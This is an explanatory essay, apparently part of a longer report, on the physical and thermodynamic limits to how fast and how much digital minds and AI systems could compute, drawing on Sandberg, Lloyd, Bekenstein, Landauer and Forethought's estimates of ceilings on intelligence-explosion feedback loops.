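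Present simulations are much slower than the 10,000-fold figure. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a record for a model of a small patch of cortex, which ran at 22.7 times the speed of the living tissue. The patch has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, and the rest was spent collecting, sending and delivering their signals. This suggests that communication can matter more to speed than how fast a transistor switches. Purpose-built circuits might do far better than these programmable chips, so the record does not refute the 10,000-fold figure.

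### Size against speed

No signal can travel faster than light, so communication takes time even in a perfect machine. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the delay with the ratio

*S* = length/(signal speed × cycle time)

which is the number of basic steps a system takes while a signal crosses it. A brain is about 0.1 metres across, its fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step. This gives *S* = 1.

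Light travels at 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> metres per second, three million times as fast as a nerve signal. A brain-sized computer with light-speed connections could therefore run about three million times as fast as a brain while keeping *S* equal to 1. At that speed it would experience a year in about ten seconds. If it ran any faster, signals between its parts would take longer, in subjective time, than they do in a brain.

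If a signal must cross a mind of any size within one millisecond of the mind's own time, the greatest possible speed-up is 300 kilometres divided by the mind's width. This limit may be too strict, because a human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg uses the longer interval to calculate that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across. The table gives the top speed relative to a human brain under both time limits.

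| Width of the mind | Time for light to cross | Top speed, allowing 1 millisecond | Top speed, allowing 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres (a brain) | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3 million | 300 million |
| 30 metres | 100 nanoseconds | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 12,700 kilometres (the Earth) | 42 milliseconds | 1/42 | 2.4 |
| 300 million kilometres (the Earth's orbit) | 17 minutes | 1/1,000,000 | 1/10,000 |

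On the stricter standard, a mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain could be no more than 30 metres wide, which is smaller than many data centres. Doubling a mind's width makes room for eight times as much hardware but halves the top speed at which it can work as a unit. A very large mind could therefore do a huge amount of thinking in total and still be slow to reach a decision. Infinite speed would require a width of zero, and even a speed-up of 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> would, on the same standard, require a mind no larger than a proton.

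Sandberg explores the other extreme with "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. One of them, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors are about 0.3 millimetres wide and take one step every trillionth of a second. Sandberg says there are 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> of them, but only about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> processors of that size would fit into the space he sets aside for them. Even that smaller number would perform about 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second.

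Most of Zeus is wiring. In Sandberg's design, the processors form a crust only 1,350 metres thick, and cables fill the interior. A sphere with twice the radius has room for eight times as many processors, but their long-distance links must also be twice as long, so the links need 16 times the space. Light takes 60 milliseconds to cross the sphere, and each processor performs 60 billion steps in that time. If each step felt like a second, a message to the far side would seem to take about 1,900 years.

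Faster components make the isolation worse. Another of Sandberg's designs, Chronos, is a sphere with a radius of only 100 kilometres, denser than any material found on Earth. Its components would work on the timescale of nuclear reactions, so each would take more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps while a signal crossed the sphere.

Sandberg thinks that large minds could cope by dividing the work, as brains already do. Fast local systems would handle most tasks, and slower, more central ones would step in when needed. With enough levels, a mind might stay unified despite long delays. But its highest-level thoughts would still be slow, and it is hard to say when such a system would be better described as a society.

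### Why a million copies do not think a million times faster

A digital mind could also try to work faster by copying itself and dividing the work among the copies. The gain depends on how much of the work the copies can do at the same time. If a meal needs 50 minutes of chopping and then 10 minutes in the oven, extra cooks can shorten the chopping, but the meal will still take at least 10 minutes.

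The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and it now bears his name. Let *s* be the fraction of a task that is serial, which means that its steps have to happen one after another, and let *N* be the number of processors or copies. Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 1% of a task must be done one step at a time, a thousand copies of a digital mind would finish it about 91 times as fast as one, and a million copies not quite 100 times as fast. Infinitely many would be exactly 100 times as fast. So even infinite computing power would not make every kind of thinking infinitely fast if it came from processors of ordinary speed.

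In a purely serial line of thought, every step needs the result of the one before, and *s* is 1. A million copies could do a million years of thinking in a year, but a problem that needed a year of consecutive steps would still take a year. Hutter makes the same point about using extra computing power to add inhabitants to a virtual world, which may help the society produce more inventions per year but doesn't make any individual think faster.

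Copies are more useful when the task can grow with their number. When Feng and colleagues enlarged their simulated brain in step with the computer, from 144 nodes (the separate units of a supercomputer) to 18,432, they kept 91% of the ideal performance. Making a simulation of fixed size run faster was harder. For half a brain, four times as many nodes gave about 3.7 times the speed, but eight times as many gave only about 5.7 times, because the computer could no longer do all its communication while it was computing. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, their simulated patch of cortex slowed from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6. Amdahl's law ignores communication time, so it never predicts such a slowdown and is, if anything, too optimistic.

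The law also undermines Solomonoff's infinity point. In his model, a research community a million times as large makes computing cheaper a million times as quickly. But if 1% of the work behind each improvement is serial, a community of any size could work at most 100 times as fast as the original one. The doubling time for computing power per dollar, initially four years, could then never fall below about 15 days, so growth could be extraordinarily fast but no more than exponential.

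Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because his researchers become faster instead of more numerous, so the serial steps speed up with everything else. But signal delay would eventually limit how fast they could think. After that, each doubling of speed would require halving the width of their minds, which means fitting the same computation into an eighth of the volume.

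## How fast can matter compute, and how much can it store?

Physics limits how much computation fits into a given space. A computer needs energy to change state quickly and enough distinguishable states to hold its data. A finite piece of matter has limited energy and a limited number of distinguishable states.

### Energy limits speed

In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are distinct, or orthogonal, if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. When an ordinary computer flips a bit from 0 to 1, its hardware passes from one distinct state to another. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

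*t* = π*ħ*/(2*E*)

where *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. A system with energy *E* can therefore change state at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) times per second.

The limit exists because a quantum state combines components of different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinct from its original state only when the components have shifted enough to cancel the overlap between the two. In the fastest case, half of the state has energy zero and half has energy 2*E*. After π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds, the component with energy 2*E* has completed half an oscillation, and the overlap is zero.

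This rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can run at most half as fast, so each extra joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, adds at most 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) used the faster rate to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer, assuming that it could use all of its mass as energy. By *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which allows 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. The computer's design does not change this total, because dividing the energy among a thousand logic gates makes each gate run a thousand times more slowly.

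These are operations on single bits, and one FLOP takes many of them. If it takes 10,000, the kilogram could run about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> minds at Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. At 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s each, the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, it could run about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

### Bremermann's older limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided a computer's energy into the smallest packets that a measurement could distinguish and assigned one bit to each. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring energy to within Δ*E* takes at least *h*/Δ*E* seconds, where *h* is 2π*ħ*. A mass *m* could then process at most *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h* bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> for a kilogram.

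Lloyd's figure is 4*mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h*, four times as high as Bremermann's, because a bit can flip in a quarter of the time that Bremermann allowed for measuring one. For long sequences of states, it is only twice as high. Bremermann also counted something slightly different, the bits passing through a machine's internal channels. His answer was close even though, as Lloyd notes, critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, which limits how fast a state can change rather than how fast its energy can be measured.

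Both limits rise with mass, but Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, argues that adding mass cannot keep shortening the steps of a processor that works one step at a time, because signals need time to cross it. A heavier processor has more energy, but it must also be wider to avoid collapsing into a black hole. Together, these constraints give a shortest step of about 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds whatever the mass, so a purely serial line of thought could never exceed about 10<sup>43</sup> steps per second.

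### Size and energy limit memory

A system with *N* distinct states can store log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Physicists count states with entropy, which is the same measure in different units. Jacob Bekenstein found a ceiling on it by considering black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Bekenstein, in *The Limits of Information*, imagines dropping an object gently into a black hole. If total entropy cannot fall, the hole must gain at least as much as the object could hold. The smallest possible gain depends only on the object's radius *R* and energy *E*, so these two quantities limit the number of bits *I* inside it:

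*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, this gives 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Another limit, the holographic bound, depends only on surface area and would allow the same ball about 7 × 10<sup>67</sup> bits. Bekenstein considers that figure exaggerated as a limit on information. Only a black hole would reach it, and one that size would have about seven times the Earth's mass.

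The Bekenstein bound on storage also implies a speed limit. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) divides the bound by 2*R*/*c*, the time light takes to cross the system. The radius cancels, leaving a maximum information rate of π*E*/(*ħ* ln 2). For a kilogram, this is 3.9 × 10<sup>51</sup> bits per second, about seven times Lloyd's figure for operations, so the storage bound gives nearly the same speed limit as his calculation.

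### A laptop at a billion degrees

Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store 2.13 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, far below Bekenstein's estimate. To find how many states known physics could supply, he imagined turning the whole kilogram into light that fills the litre. He counted only photons, which makes the figure a lower estimate, but even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

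Light this dense has a temperature of 587 million kelvin. Lloyd calls the machine the "ultimate laptop" and compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip more than 10<sup>19</sup> times per second, or about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. The laptop would therefore be good at work that it could divide into independent parts, but poor at long chains of reasoning.

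The laptop has to get rid of errors as heat, and Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun.

A cooler version would store one bit on each atomic nucleus and compute with the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. Lloyd estimates that it would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow, since reading even 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another at 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second would take thousands of years.

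### Compressing it into a black hole

Compressing the ultimate laptop doesn't change its maximum speed, because its energy stays the same. It does reduce the memory, at first in proportion to the fourth root of the volume, so a computer with a ten-thousandth of the volume has a tenth of the memory. But signals have a shorter distance to travel, which makes the machine better at serial work.

The process ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> metres, about a trillionth the width of a proton. It could hold 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or roughly five petabytes. A signal could travel around it in less time than a bit takes to flip, so the whole machine would work as a single unit.

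| One kilogram of computer | Operations per second | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Light filling one litre | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

Black holes turn into radiation over time, and small ones do so very quickly. Lloyd estimates that this one would last about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, long enough for roughly 10<sup>32</sup> operations. A formula in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* by Reilly and Lloyd (2025) gives a lifetime of about 8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> seconds, which is longer but not much more practical.

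Using the black hole as a computer would also require reading the answer from its radiation. This assumes that black holes scramble information instead of destroying it, as many physicists now believe. Even if they do, Reilly and Lloyd doubt that the computer would work. Correcting errors would produce more waste information than the hole could store unless errors were no more frequent than about one in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, according to their formula for a one-kilogram hole. The computation needed to unscramble the radiation might also take impossibly long.

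### Gravity limits any region

Adding energy to a computer of fixed size can make it faster, but gravity also limits this approach. *Physical limits on information processing* (Hsu, 2006) shows this by combining the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the hoop conjecture, which holds that too much energy in too small a space must collapse into a black hole. The most energy a region can hold without collapsing is proportional to its width, so its maximum processing rate is too. A region twice as wide has eight times the volume but can perform only twice as many operations per second.

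Hsu leaves out constant factors, but the usual formula for a black hole's radius gives a limit of about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> operations per second for a one-litre ball. *Information, information processing and gravity* (Hsu, 2007) uses the same conjecture to derive a limit on the information a region can hold. By this argument, no computer of finite size can have infinite speed or infinite memory, however much energy its builders have.

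### The observable universe so far

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies the same reasoning to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. Lloyd estimates the energy of all the matter in that volume, converts it into operations per second, and multiplies by the universe's age, which he takes to be about ten billion years. He concludes that the universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations. He estimates that all the computers people had built by then had performed no more than about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

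If all this matter became radiation, it could store about 10<sup>90</sup> bits. Including gravity might raise the figure to 10<sup>120</sup>, which Lloyd and Reilly use in *Natural Intelligence* (2025). All these numbers are rough because Lloyd drops factors smaller than about ten.

Lloyd suggests three ways to read the estimate. It is the most computing that all the matter in the universe could have done so far if it had been organised into a computer, and the least that a quantum computer would need to do to simulate the universe. More controversially, it is the amount of computing the universe has done, if every physical change counts as a computation. Only the first reading matters for a digital mind, and it does not set a limit for all future time.

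### Do the bounds limit computation?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can change to a distinct state. Lloyd assumes that each logical operation needs one such change, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that a quantum computer can compute without making one for every operation.

Jordan's design has one register for the data and another that acts as a clock, recording which step the computation has reached. The clock is in a superposition, a quantum combination of many readings, spread over about as many steps as the computation contains. Idle steps before and after the computation ensure that none of it has been done at the start and nearly all of it has been done at the end.

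As this broad wave moves along the clock, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment before, so the two states are not distinct. Whether a computation has a million steps or a billion, it passes through only about three distinct states and takes about as long as flipping a single bit at the same energy. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, also uses states that are not fully distinct, and solves a problem with one quantum bit faster than the limit allows for classical hardware.

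Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, but his design doesn't give unlimited speed. If the forces between its parts have a fixed strength, longer computations need less energy but don't run any faster. Making them faster at a fixed energy would require forces that grow stronger as the computation gets longer, and Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this. Nobody knew whether such a low-energy computer could withstand noise.

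Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and suggests that the speed of signals and the density of quantum bits could set a limit. Two neighbouring bits cannot interact until a signal has passed between them. In a one-litre computer with 10<sup>25</sup> quantum bits, light takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> seconds to travel between neighbours. The computer could then perform at most a few times 10<sup>42</sup> two-bit operations per second, regardless of its energy.

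Lloyd's limit still applies to a digital mind on a classical computer, because each of the computer's logic gates produces a distinct state. Such a mind also couldn't fit infinitely many steps into the continuous change between two states. *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics* (Margolus, 2021) shows that when a system's range of energies is finite, its values at separate moments determine everything it does in between. Similarly, digital audio needs only a limited number of samples per second to reproduce every frequency up to some maximum.

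### Do they depend on known physics?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem assumes only standard quantum mechanics. Hsu's argument also assumes the hoop conjecture, which simulations and calculations of particle collisions support but nobody had proved when he wrote. The black hole computer is more speculative. Lloyd says whether anyone could build one, even in principle, depends on a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

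The original Bekenstein bound did not define its terms precisely, as Hayden and Wang (2023) explain in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*. The physicist Horacio Casini later proved a precise version, but it concerns how well one can distinguish a state from empty space, which is not quite the same as how much a computer can store.

Hayden and Wang therefore tested the bound on communication between a stationary sender and an accelerating receiver who can see only part of space. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but not for zero-bits, a weaker kind of quantum information. The amount of zero-bits that could get through grew without limit as the number of particle types increased. When Hayden and Wang restricted the space and energy available to both sender and receiver, the bound held for zero-bits too. This seems the relevant case for a self-contained computer, which must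 write and read its memory within the same limits.

Extra types of particle might provide more states without more energy, which is a more general problem. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) argue that quantum gravity rules out an unlimited number of particle types, but their argument also relies on a conjecture.

New physics could therefore change some of these numbers, perhaps by a lot, but an argument for infinite computing power would need a theory that removed the limits altogether.

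### Are the bounds too loose to matter?

A more practical objection is that the bounds are so far above what real machines achieve that we can learn almost nothing about those machines from them. According to Lloyd, the gap exists because nearly all of a normal computer's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and because the machine uses billions of electrons to store a bit that could fit on one.

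The gap remains large even counting only the energy a chip uses for computing. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10<sup>−16</sup> joules per operation. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, that is enough energy to change a state in less than 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> seconds. Each cycle of a 3 GHz processor takes over 100 million times as long. Heat, manufacturing and the cost of electricity will probably stop progress long before quantum mechanics does, so the bounds are of little use for predicting the computers of the next few decades.

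Bremermann heard the same complaint from colleagues, who wanted sharper estimates for particular systems. He replied that his limit was valuable because it applied to every possible design. That is a good answer to the assumption of infinite computing power. A machine that starts at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second reaches Lloyd's limit for a kilogram after about 115 doublings. If the true limit were a million times lower, the machine would reach it 20 doublings sooner. Either way, a computer of fixed mass cannot keep doubling its speed forever.

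A digital mind could try to get past the limits on its speed and memory by adding mass. In Jafari and colleagues' model of AI growth, the maximum computing rate is proportional to the system's total energy, and the maximum memory is proportional to its energy times its radius. Both limits rise as the machine grows, but it cannot expand faster than light. Hsu argues that a machine's maximum computing power is proportional to its radius. If so, even a machine expanding at the speed of light could raise that maximum only in proportion to time. After four years, when Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity, the maximum would be about 10<sup>94</sup> operations per second.

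## How much thinking can the available energy pay for?

Lloyd's limits concern the energy a computer contains. Real computers also use energy as they run, turning electricity into heat. A digital mind can therefore think only as much as its power supply allows, and physics sets a minimum amount of energy for one of the most common steps in computing.

### The price of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release heat. The minimum is

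*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two distinct states, so the difference between them must end up in the motions of the surrounding atoms. That raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, which at temperature *T* means at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

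Ordinary logic routinely loses information. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

In 2012 physicists from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern measured the heat from erasing a single bit for the first time. Four years later another team flipped a magnetic bit using only 44% more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's principle. Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, think the usual derivations of the principle are circular, but most physicists accept it.

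The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. Sandberg notes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that very cold computers could be much more energy-efficient than a brain at body temperature. On Earth, though, a refrigerator has to pump the heat into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one uses as much energy as the colder chip saves.

### How many FLOP does a joule buy?

Forethought uses Landauer's minimum to estimate an upper limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers as input and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Rounding this to ten erasures gives about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. The best chips in early 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, which leaves room for improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

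The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is well established, but ten erasures per FLOP is an optimistic guess. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them lose information. At 300 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling would be about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per joule, which would leave five orders of magnitude for improvement. At 10,000 erasures per FLOP, three and a half orders of magnitude would remain.

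Whole data centres are also less efficient than the best chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name has 946 megawatts of power for its hardware and the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so the site gets roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, a quarter of Forethought's figure.

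The table gives the power one digital mind would need to run at human speed, for several estimates of a brain's computing capacity. A living brain uses about 20 watts.

| Computing power needed | At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule | At 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 100 watts | 0.00003 watts |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 100 kilowatts | 0.03 watts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 100 megawatts | 33 watts |
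| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s | 1 terawatt | 330 kilowatts |

The physicist Lawrence Krauss used energy as an argument against digital minds. He wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years. Sandberg replied that, at the average efficiency of computers then in use, ten terawatts would power 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, more than most estimates for a brain. The chips in Forethought's comparison could perform that many FLOP per second on 40 megawatts.

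The brain may be far from the thermodynamic limit. Sandberg cites a simple neuron model in which each nerve impulse loses about one bit of information. At 10<sup>11</sup> impulses per second, the Landauer limit for a whole brain would be about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> watts, nearly 11 orders of magnitude less than the brain uses. But nobody knows whether impulses are the right thing to count.

### Three feedback loops and their ceilings

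More efficient chips are only one way to get more thinking done. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods and other programs. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. Whether these loops would sustain themselves is a separate question from how far they could go.

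Each loop has its own delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although smaller changes to a finished model take much less time. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but doubling the number of existing chips might take a year. New chip factories take years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the software loop to start first and the production loop last.

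Forethought estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute before it reaches physical limits. The table shows these ceilings beside the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues multiply to get tenfold growth a year. The comparison is based on the assumptions that rising investment means more chips and that computing per joule improves as fast as computing per dollar.

| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Recent growth per year | Years to the ceiling at that rate |
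|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Better chips | 6 | 1.5-fold | 34 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 14 | 2.5-fold | 35 |

The total is 32 orders of magnitude if all the Sun's energy is used. It sometimes appears as 33 because Davidson and colleagues give 13 orders of magnitude for software in their summary but 12 in their main text.

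Energy sets the production ceiling. By Forethought's estimate, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might raise the whole economy's energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined 300,000-fold increase in the energy available to AI chips. Humanity already uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so a 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. The nine further orders of magnitude would need collectors in space, surrounding the Sun. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output very well, but nobody knows whether such a structure is practical.

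Epoch AI estimates that AI computing was already using tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, which is on the order of 1% of the world's electricity. In one scenario in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for about half of that.

### How solid is the software figure?

The software estimate, twelve orders of magnitude, is the largest and least certain of the separate estimates. It comes from comparing training an AI system with educating a person.

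If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 years. Forethought compares this with a hypothetical GPT-6 that would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train. This model would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. If it matched the ablest people, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Since brains exist, software at least that much more efficient must be possible.

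Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that learning could become another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in the human brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they take in teaches them little. Their brains have to be built from living cells, and they can share what they know only through language. Evolution found the brain's design by blind search, and people differ so much in ability that the typical brain is clearly not the best possible one. Together with the earlier gains up to the brain's level, the total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint of 12.

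The gap of five orders of magnitude in the first step depends on two uncertain numbers. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, implies that a person's lifetime learning takes 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the gap could be three to seven orders of magnitude. The training figure of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP may also be too high. OpenAI had a real GPT-6 by September 2026, but Colossus 2 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 17 months to perform that many operations, so the real model probably took much less. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is enough to match the most able people, the gap shrinks by two more orders of magnitude.

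The second step is mostly judgement. Davidson and Houlden estimated a range for each possible improvement, and the upper ends add up to about 14 orders of magnitude. They cut this to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice. They acknowledged that such gains would far exceed anything on record, since the largest well-documented improvement in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude. However, that record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how little computation people now need to reach an old level of ability, and there may be less left to save on a modest ability than on a more advanced one.

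Software for training could become about 5 orders of magnitude more efficient with the least favourable numbers at every step, and 17 with the most favourable. This estimate leaves out improvements made after training, which would add to the gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that some of these improvements help as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute.

### What the Sun could pay for

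The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. At 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, that is enough power for about 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>31</sup> digital minds at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. If each mind needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, it could still run 10<sup>25</sup> minds, more than a quadrillion for every person alive.

All this energy would have to leave as heat. In space, the only way to lose heat for long is to radiate it, and a surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre. The computer's outer surface would therefore have to be a shell about 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Light would take 29 minutes to cross it, which is too slow for the shell to work as a single fast mind, though it could house an enormous population of minds.

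This limit is much tighter than the one set by quantum mechanics. The Sun's total output could power about 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> bit erasures per second at room temperature, while Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter is about 4,000 times as many operations per second.

At tenfold growth a year, effective compute would rise by 32 orders of magnitude in 32 years. Growth could also speed up. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so. They point out that fruit flies already multiply at a similar rate, since a pair can become about 200 adults in eight days, each with a new brain. Thirty-two orders of magnitude is about 106 doublings, so at one a day effective compute would reach the ceiling in three and a half months, though the ceiling would be no higher.

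### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid such steps. A controlled-NOT gate, for example, takes two bits, leaves the first alone, and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original pair, so no information is lost. A similar gate with three bits can perform AND while keeping its inputs. Any computation can run on gates of this kind, an approach called reversible computing.

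A machine that never erases anything soon fills up with intermediate results. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing them. The machine computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and needs room for the intermediate results, but in theory the energy lost per step can be made as small as desired.

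Circuits that recover their electric charge after use must run slowly to save energy. The heat from each operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed loses about a tenth of the energy per operation. Ten such circuits do as much work as the original on about a tenth of the power, so the method saves electricity by using more hardware. This suits a large population of minds, but one mind following a single line of thought would think more slowly.

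Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer uses energy to correct errors, because it must erase bits that have flipped by accident. If one operation in a billion goes wrong and each repair takes ten erasures, the computer averages one erasure per hundred million operations. That would raise Forethought's ceiling enormously, but the ceiling would remain finite as long as any errors occurred. Setting new memory to a known state, which must happen before the computer can write to it, also uses energy.

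Hardware that uses reversible logic can still waste energy in other ways. Quantum computers use reversible gates, but their refrigerators and control electronics consume far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a silicon test chip that recovered part of the energy in its circuits. The chip is still far from a reversible processor that could run a mind, and today's AI data centres use conventional, irreversible chips.

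### Is there a minimum price for learning?

A digital mind has to learn as well as calculate. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, ask how much a system can learn per joule, where learning is measured as the number of new bits about its environment that the system stores. A system that keeps reusing the same memory must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each new bit over a full cycle. At room temperature, this limits learning to 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule, the same as the limit for erasures.

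The argument depends on reusing memory. Takahashi and Hayashi imagine a reversible computer that copies *n* unknown bits from its environment into a register of *n* bits, all set to 0. The register then holds all the information in those bits, and the computer can release arbitrarily little heat in copying them. But preparing the blank register already took energy. The copying must also get slower and slower as the heat approaches zero, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule.

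A mind that learns forever, even a digital one, must therefore either keep adding blank memory or keep using energy to erase what it has stored.

Present AI systems are far below this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compared two language models of the Pythia family, one with 410 million adjustable numbers and the other with a billion. The larger model predicted text better, saving about 450 million bits over a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but training it took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules. The extra energy therefore saved about a tenth of a bit per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the limit. The comparison is loose, because the same model would have looked ten times as efficient if it had predicted ten billion tokens. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute present inefficiency to algorithms and engineering, and say thermodynamics has little to do with it.

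### Where things stand in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Combined with threefold annual software gains, this increases effective compute about eightfold a year. At that rate, growing by 32 orders of magnitude would take about 36 years.

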